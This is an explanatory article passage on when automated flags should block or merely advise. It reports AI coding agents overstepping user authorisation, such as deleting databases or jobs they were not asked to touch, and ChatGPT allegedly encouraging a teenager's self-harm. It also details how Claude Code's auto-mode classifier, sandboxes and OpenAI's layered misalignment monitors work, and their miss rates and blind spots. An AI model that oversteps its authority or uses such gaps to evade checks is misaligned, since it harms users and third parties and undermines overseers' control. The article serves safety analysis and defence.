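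A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the seven, the lowest share of any group, although they didn't feel noticeably less in control than the others. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. The result still suggests that a rule that refers the decision back to the user offers little protection.

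Showing people what an action will lead to may help them catch dangerous actions more than adding rules would. An action can be harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that shows what the pending action will lead to, given what the agent has already done. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than people who had the same evidence in a log, though the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

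### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live service's production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

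This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and cautious users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so its harm rates depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that six in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in either mode, and that the monitoring flags all six. If it also flags 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto-mode sessions, serious harm will appear in 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, even though neither mode is safer. The real figures are consistent with the experiment but add little evidence.

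### How the classifier decides

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and later on all of them. The classifier reviews most shell commands and network requests. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead immediately without its review, and the user's own rules settle some other cases.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and for 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

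| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 90 blocks would be correct with the first stage alone, and about one in six with both stages. The 17% miss rate comes from roughly nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

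The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier's input doesn't always show where the agent got a detail. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier's rules block this because the job could have belonged to someone else.

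In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. To lift a block under the current rules, a user must name both the action and specifically what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

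Under those rules, the classifier should by default block the deletion of a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. "Free up storage space" doesn't name a database, so the agent would have to find another way or ask, and the developer wouldn't have to catch the deletion at prompt forty-one.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to continue the task with a safer approach instead of trying to get round the block. A false block therefore usually requires one retry and none of the developer's attention. This makes it reasonable to block on flags that would be too unreliable to keep showing a person. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

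After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. These prompts are much rarer and more selective than the ones in Anthropic's experiment, so people may take them more seriously. But they also appear when the agent is stuck and the user wants it to continue. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems. That may well be true, but it also gives users a reason to approve the action.

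### Tests on harder tasks

Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, worked with Anthropic to test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so it had learned more than how to recognise particular examples.

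An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. They judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier never received 36.8% of all the actions because it doesn't review ordinary edits to project files.

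Of the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no sign that an action was out of scope. Making the classifier stricter wouldn't have fixed that, because it would have blocked more of both.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. They also tested the version available in April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements. But people often give vague instructions, as did the developer who asked an agent to free up storage. If the request doesn't specify what the agent may delete, a classifier that reads only the request and the command may have to guess. Asking the user "Which databases do you mean?" would be more useful here than either allowing or blocking the command.

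### Judging what a command does

Even a clear approval request may not be enough, because a command's text doesn't always reveal its effects. A developer might ask an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The standard command for this follows instructions stored in the project, and those instructions could also delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs the command first and judges it afterwards.

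Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment and runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It then writes a short report that includes changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

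The researchers tested Caper on 682 existing tasks and on 102 new ones in which an innocent-looking tool secretly damaged a file. Each new task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so an ideal system would block the damaging task and allow its twin.

| | Existing tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
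| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in a different setup from the one Anthropic's customers use. They ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. Anthropic's own model might have done better on the existing tasks. Wu and colleagues also designed both Caper and the hidden-damage tasks, and they corrected what they considered errors in the scoring of the existing tasks, though Caper still came first under the original scoring.

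However, a better model would still have had trouble with the twins. Each twin had the same request and command as its dangerous task, so a classifier that saw only those had no basis for telling the two apart. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins, while Caper blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the twins.

When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's approver the whole conversation but no report of the effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking a model to predict the effects from the code reduced harm but left that false-block rate unchanged. Reporting the observed effects lowered it. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report, about as long as without it, and the container added roughly half a second to each approved command.

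This approach works best when the damage would happen inside the container. Caper can't undo a message that has left the computer, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. In the deletion case, it could report that the command had tried to contact a shared database, but it couldn't show what the deletion would do to the other two teams. Its report also covers only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time. A company could learn more by running the deletion on a copy of the database, if it had one, but someone would still need to know who used the original.

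The same evidence could also help people. A prompt reading "this will delete 12,000 records used by two other services" would be far easier to judge than the command itself. Wu and colleagues tested only an AI approver, so we don't yet know how much the evidence would help a developer on their fiftieth prompt.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, would rather not depend on anyone's judgement of each command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argued that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature, and that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on which files and network addresses they can use. If a classifier allows a command it previously blocked, such as one to delete the production database, the command will still fail in a sandbox that has no access to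 that database.

Five months later, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wanted more independent evidence, especially on prompt injection, in which hostile text that the agent reads takes over its behaviour. Anthropic had hired the firm Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, even with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Most of the resistance must therefore have come from the models themselves, so the test could show very little about what auto mode added.

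Sandboxes also have drawbacks. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Developers may respond by allowing more access than necessary. A sandbox also doesn't distinguish good uses of permitted access from bad ones. An agent whose job is to delete abandoned databases needs permission to delete databases, so preventing it from deleting the wrong one requires a further check.

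Access limits and a classifier work well together. A developer could give the agent access only to their own team's databases and let the classifier judge deletions there. A classifier mistake could still destroy the team's own data, but not other teams' data. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox and auto mode can run at the same time, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

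### Flags on an AI company's own agents

AI companies also watch the agents they use internally, which may be more capable than any they have released. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a series of automated layers that come before any human response:

1. Activation probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer that is itself an AI model.
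3. An AI agent that investigates.
4. A further automated investigation.

A person at the end of this series should see far fewer harmless cases than a developer who must approve every command. That avoids much of the habituation in Anthropic's experiment, but each layer can miss a real incident. If each of four layers passed on 95% of the real incidents it received, only 81% would reach a person (0.95⁴). OpenAI tests for missed incidents with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the company wants similar monitoring of internal coding agents to become standard across the industry.

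Timing also limits what a flag can do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, explains that monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system detects a problem. The system can stop the agent's next request, but it can't reverse completed actions. OpenAI advises businesses not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended task. That person could still change an exposed password before anyone used it, but couldn't recover a deleted database that had no backup.

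## What happens after an AI company flags a dangerous user?

An AI company can shut down an agent it runs, but it has much less power over a person. It can refuse to help someone who seems to be planning an attack and close their account, but only the police can search their house. A misuse flag can therefore have full authority over what a chatbot answers but be only advisory on whether to warn anyone.

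### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the maker of ChatGPT handles flags about violence. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of danger. When they flag an account, a trained reviewer reads the messages around the flagged one and looks for patterns over time, because software can pick out an alarming phrase without determining what the user meant. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review, or decide that the user's offence calls for a ban. Users can appeal.

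A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Software can take some of the milder steps by itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises measures that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also be more cautious about sharing risky information with users whose recent chats show warning signs.

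| Response | Who decides | What a mistake costs a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an answer | Software | One answer |
| End a chat | Software | One conversation |
| Ban the account | A reviewer, subject to appeal | The whole service |
| Tell the police | Investigators, with expert help in hard cases | Privacy, and possibly liberty |

The flag blocks in the first two rows and advises in the last two. This order is sensible because the software has less authority as its mistakes become more harmful. But it also makes the step most likely to stop an attack depend on a few people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A referral to the police is also an advisory flag, because they have to decide whether to act on it.

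### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled a flagged user in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, the company's software flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to link to the first.

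Police say the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

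The Wall Street Journal reported that the decision had divided OpenAI's staff. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that students, teachers and a principal filed against OpenAI in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him, and alleges that chief executive Sam Altman approved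 it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

British Columbia's government has also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases the allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's report.

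OpenAI denies these claims. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that public relations played no part in the decision and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon also said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In a December 2026 court filing, the company said that Altman was not involved either, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). These denials don't establish who made the final decision, and the court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

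Outsiders have had little chance to judge the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a federal judge ruled that most of the exchanges could become public once specific guidance about weapons and explosives is removed. The chats may show how strong the warning signs were, but they probably won't show who overruled whom.

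### A problem with the threshold

The software flagged the right account, reviewers read the conversations, and a dozen people reportedly argued about them, so alert fatigue doesn't explain what happened. More likely, OpenAI required too much evidence before calling the police, or the wrong people made the decision.

The best evidence about the threshold comes from OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. This is an important admission, although the conversations surely look more alarming in hindsight.

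The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may have been as much of an obstacle as the missing details. The attack came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer could have correctly judged that nothing was about to happen and, following the rule, not called the police. OpenAI's published policy now accepts weaker evidence of an imminent risk but still requires the risk to be imminent, so people who become dangerous slowly could still fall below the threshold.

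O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so some of it probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had already banned for violence against the new criteria, since lowering the threshold only for new flags doesn't correct old mistakes. That might have brought this account back to a reviewer in time.

It is harder to tell whether the wrong people made the decision, because the parties disagree about who made it. If managers overruled a recommendation from the investigators, looser criteria would have helped only if the managers had followed them. But if the investigators disagreed among themselves, which is consistent with the newspaper's account, someone had to decide, and a decision against referral doesn't by itself show a bad motive.

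The ban cut off the user's access to ChatGPT but did nothing to stop them from getting a gun, and OpenAI could not see what they did next until the second account appeared. In its December filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged the user to seek professional help more than 500 times. EconoTimes doesn't break these figures down by account. Whatever the split, hundreds of refusals to the same person are a warning sign, and software could count them and alert a reviewer even without a record of the earlier ban.

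Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have found no grounds to act in June 2025. But they could have combined the chats, which were all OpenAI's reviewers had, with other information, such as the simulated mass shooting that Van Rootselaar allegedly created on the gaming platform Roblox.

### Why not report every alarming conversation?

Reporting every flagged user to the police would have caught this case, but the police would also have received reports about a huge number of people who were writing crime novels, venting after a fight or asking about the news. Suppose reviewers read alarming conversations from 10,000 people in three months, and ten of those people will go on to attack someone. The table uses invented figures to compare three referral rules.

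| Rule | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criteria | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Looser criteria | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Refer everyone | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

Moving from the strict criteria to the looser ones adds about 112 harmless people for each additional attacker referred. Moving from the looser criteria to referring everyone adds about 4,700 per additional attacker. The first change might well be worth making if the police respond with a short visit, but it is much harder to justify if they respond with an arrest. The second would probably overwhelm the police and hide the real threats among thousands of false ones, as happened with the security analysts' alerts.

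A referral can lead to the arrest of the person reported, as it did in a recent case in Brazil. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), which carries a BBC report, describes a 36-year-old farmer who spent nearly two months sending ChatGPT messages about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The police arrested the farmer on 19 June because the messages suggested he planned to kill the boy before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope.

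The farmer spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him because of delays in the police investigation, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September, and his lawyer said he had been talking nonsense to a chatbot. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man who would never have hurt anyone. Either way, it is hard to fault the police for acting quickly when the messages gave a date.

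The chats are also incomplete evidence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the defence's claim that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A threat that looks spontaneous on its own may look different if the chatbot had just suggested a violent story. Legal experts interviewed for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the importance of the whole conversation.

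A false accusation can continue to affect a user after police have cleared them. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported the following year.

Google made that report under a US law that requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. The law leaves companies little discretion, which is easier to defend for images than for conversations. Possessing such an image is usually a crime, and software can recognise many of the images by matching them to known ones, whereas describing violence to a chatbot is usually legal and no database can show whether the person means it. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, nevertheless told NPR that leaving companies to regulate themselves is risky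 and that the law should require them to report violent threats. Such a law would still need to set a threshold for which threats companies must report.

Privacy is another reason for caution. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some of them are trying to talk themselves out of violence. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Police referrals could prevent some attacks but remove the chance to calm other people down. To say which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how many people react this way.

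OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. O'Leary put its users in the hundreds of millions, so it reported roughly one user in a million, or fewer. The company says these referrals are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo points out that it hasn't published how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. One of the two news reports OpenAI cited to support its claim was about the Brazilian farmer.

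OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. Without that, a rise from 200 to 400 referrals could mean that OpenAI was catching twice as many attackers or reporting twice as many harmless people.

### Self-harm flags and the Raine lawsuit

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the flag and decided not to call the police. Adam Raine's parents allege that in their son's case, software repeatedly flagged his messages and nobody did anything. Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. His parents' lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of assisting and encouraging him, as AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it* recounts.

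According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. His parents allege that the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated OpenAI's terms of use by bypassing the safeguards, and that he had considered suicide before he began using ChatGPT.

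Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times while nobody reads the flags. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm in conversations. If so, no operator was responsible for these flags, and a better detector or a lower threshold would not have helped until OpenAI gave someone the job of responding.

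The volume would have made that a big job. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each of a week's one million cases would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers. But a company could start with the people its software flags most often and most confidently, because 23 high-confidence flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence than one flag on each of 23 accounts.

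Responding to a suicidal user is also different from responding to a violent one. In *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, OpenAI said it directed suicidal users to helplines and sent only plans to harm others to human reviewers. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. That was defensible, since an unexpected visit from armed officers can endanger someone in crisis. Automatically ending the chat could also do harm if the person is talking to no one else. A better use of blocking authority is to withhold dangerous information and keep the conversation going.

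OpenAI has since added a step between giving a user a helpline number and contacting the police. If its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may notify the parent. It also announced a way for adults to name a trusted contact. OpenAI reports that, with a newer method of giving ChatGPT context from earlier conversations, safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely.

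### Blocking weapons requests in real time

AI companies give flags far more authority when a request could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate AI models trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content. In the original design, from January 2025, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. If either detects dangerous content, it stops the exchange immediately, without a reviewer.

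Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick its model into giving forbidden answers. The model alone blocked 14%. Adding the classifiers raised this to more than 95%, but also increased refusals in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. A version that needs less computation, which Anthropic described in January 2026, refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

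Even with a false positive rate of 0.05%, most blocks are probably mistakes. Suppose that one request in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, and that the classifier catches it. It will also block about 500 other requests, so only about one block in 500 will be correct. Sending the police to all 500 users would do a great deal of harm. A biology student who is refused loses one reply, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered vetted researchers a way to get wider access.

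One reason for the different treatment is that a biological weapon could kill far more people than a gun. Another is that making such a weapon takes specialist knowledge the attacker may lack, so a chatbot's refusal may block a necessary step. Someone planning a shooting needs a gun and a place, and can usually go ahead without a chatbot's help. A refusal would therefore do much less to prevent a shooting, and warning someone who can intervene matters more.

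Real-time blocks are less reliable against users who keep trying, and a single success rate doesn't reflect this. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a similar monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models would have blocked 98.7% of risky biological prompts from testers, but acknowledged that the test didn't account for people who try again after a refusal. If an attacker had a 4.4% chance of getting through on each attempt, as in Anthropic's first test, and the attempts were independent, 16 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. In practice, a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real chance could be higher or lower. A company can reduce the risk by sending users with many blocked requests to a human reviewer, who can stop further attempts by closing the account.

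## When should a flag block instead of advise?

Anthropic's weapons classifiers can be worth using even if only one block in 500 is correct, because a harmless user who is blocked by mistake loses only one reply. How much authority a flag should have therefore depends on its accuracy, the harm each kind of mistake does, and how well a person would make the same decision.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

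*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the expected cost of each. Expected cost here means the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. Calculating it requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of both the person and the machine. It also requires the base rate of failures and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, which are the same for both.

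If we count a miss as the loss compared with a hit, and a false alarm as the loss compared with correct silence, the expected cost per case is

base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The job should go to the candidate with the lower total.

Anthropic's figures for its coding agent give an easy case for blocking. Its testers missed 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands, and its users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier in the agent's auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. These rates come from different sets of commands, but if they hold for the same work, the classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than people do, so it is the better choice however harmful each kind is.

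Suppose a careful reviewer checks every action, misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones, and that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, the reviewer would miss 10 dangerous actions, and the classifier would miss 17. But the reviewer would also stop about 100,000 harmless actions, compared with about 4,000 for the classifier. The reviewer is the better choice only if a miss does at least 13,700 times as much harm as a false alarm.

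Companies can usually have software screen every action and a person review the few it flags. They then only have to decide whether the software should stop a flagged action or leave that choice to the person.

### A rule for flagged actions

The answer depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flag is right, which is its positive predictive value.
- *M* is the cost of letting a dangerous action through.
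- *B* is the cost of a false block.
- *R* is the cost of having the operator review the flag.
- *h* is the chance that the operator stops the action if it is dangerous. (In the earlier calculation about incentives, *h* stood for harm.)
- *f* is the chance that the operator stops the action if it is harmless.

A blocking flag can make only one mistake at this point, which is to stop a harmless action. Its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. With an advisory flag, every case costs *R* to review. The operator may also let a dangerous action through or stop a harmless one, so the expected cost is

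*R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Blocking is better when its cost is the lower of the two, which simplifies to

*p*(1 − *h*)*M* + *R* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B*

The left side is the harm that blocking prevents, from dangerous actions the operator would have let through, plus the review time it saves. The right side is the loss from blocking harmless actions that the operator would have let through. Actions that the operator would have stopped anyway appear on neither side, because both designs stop them. If someone has to examine a false block before lifting it, *B* includes that person's time.

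### A flag that is wrong 98% of the time

Suppose again that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the software flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Then

*p* = (0.0001 × 0.83) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.83 + 0.9999 × 0.004) ≈ 0.02

Only about 2% of the flags are right. Now suppose the operator stops 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones, and that reviews cost nothing. Blocking is better if

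0.02 × 0.864 × *M* > 0.98 × 0.97 × *B*

so a miss has to cost more than about 55 times as much as a false block. The table shows where this figure comes from, and compares it with the result for a careful reviewer who stops 90% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones.

| Out of 1,000 flags | Typical operator | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the person would let through | 17 | 2 |
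| Harmless actions the person would let through | 951 | 882 |
| Extra harmless actions blocked per extra dangerous one | 55 | 441 |

The base rate and the careful reviewer's figures are invented. The others are measured, but the 83% hit rate comes from only 52 of Anthropic's cases, and the 13.6% comes from testers who saw mostly routine prompts rather than rare flags. The 3% is the share of all prompts that real users refuse, not the share of false flags.

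Even so, the example shows that it can make sense to let a flag block actions even if it is nearly always wrong. Losses 55 times as large as the harm from a false block are common when a false block does little harm. In auto mode, a false block usually just makes the agent retry once. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs, which would have done far more harm than dozens of retries.

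In the database deletion example from the beginning, whether the flag should block depends heavily on how much time a false block wastes. Losing the database would set the other teams back 200 hours of work. If a false block takes one minute, a miss wastes 12,000 times as much time, and the flag should block even if the developer is careful. But if the owner is on holiday and the developer loses a full working day to the four-day wait, a miss wastes only 25 times as much time, and the flag should stay advisory.

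The company could change that by naming a deputy who can release the command within an hour. This would raise the ratio to 200, enough to justify blocking for a typical developer but not for a careful one. Halving the detector's false-alarm rate would help less, because the typical developer's threshold would fall from 55 to about 27, still slightly above the current ratio of 25.

Reviews also take operators' time. If a review is as disruptive as a false block, blocking is less disruptive overall than asking, even if misses do no harm, because operators spend time on every flag and still stop some harmless actions. A review can easily be that disruptive with coding agents, since a prompt interrupts a person, while a false block may only make the agent try again.

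A company can also remove the flag and let the action run, at an expected cost of *pM*. An advisory flag compares best with the alternatives when removing the flag and blocking every flagged action would cost the same. At that point, asking the operator saves (*h* − *f*)(1 − *p*)*B* and costs *R*. An advisory flag is therefore never the best of the three options unless

*R* < (*h* − *f*)(1 − *p*)*B*

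The difference *h* − *f* measures how well the operator tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. For the typical operator, asking for a review is worthwhile only if the review causes less than about a tenth of the loss from a false block. For the careful reviewer, the limit rises to 78%. If an operator approves dangerous and harmless actions equally often, asking for a review is pointless, however serious the danger.

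### How the time available changes the answer

An operator's performance can change within seconds. Inagaki's takeoff analysis, mentioned at the beginning, shows how this affects authority. It models a pilot who gets an engine-failure alert while speeding down the runway. The right response depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should abort the takeoff below V1, but at or above V1 should take off and then make an emergency landing.

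The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to slow down. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who can't decide whether the alert is true, and for pilots who misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki calculated the expected loss given that the alert has sounded, so the comparison resembles the blocking rule.

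The result was that the pilot should decide at low speeds, and the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

The coding example roughly illustrates why authority might shift from the operator to the machine under time pressure. Suppose a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block. An operator with plenty of time might perform like the careful reviewer, whose threshold is 441, and should keep the decision. If time pressure reduces the same operator's performance to the testers' level, the threshold falls to 55 and the machine should decide.

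A better display can help, but perhaps not enough. Many cockpits show the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message during an emergency. Inagaki proved that pilots could keep authority at all speeds only with a different display, such as one that shows "Go" or "Abort". But in later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as switching authority did. Wrongly continuing and wrongly aborting a takeoff are both dangerous. In the original paper on the model, Inagaki noted that wrongly aborted takeoffs led to overrun accidents every year.

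The case for automatic action is stronger in cars than in aircraft because drivers have less training and less time to respond. Inagaki (2005) points out in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that a collision-avoidance instruction reaches a trained pilot 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, whereas a car's collision warning may reach an ordinary driver only a few seconds before impact.

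Sometimes people respond to a warning and still need the machine to act. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, had extended the speed brakes to descend faster when a pull-up warning sounded. They immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but they forgot to retract the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted the brakes automatically, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. In the blocking rule, *p* would have been close to 1 and *B* close to zero.

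### Braking for the driver, or refusing a lane change

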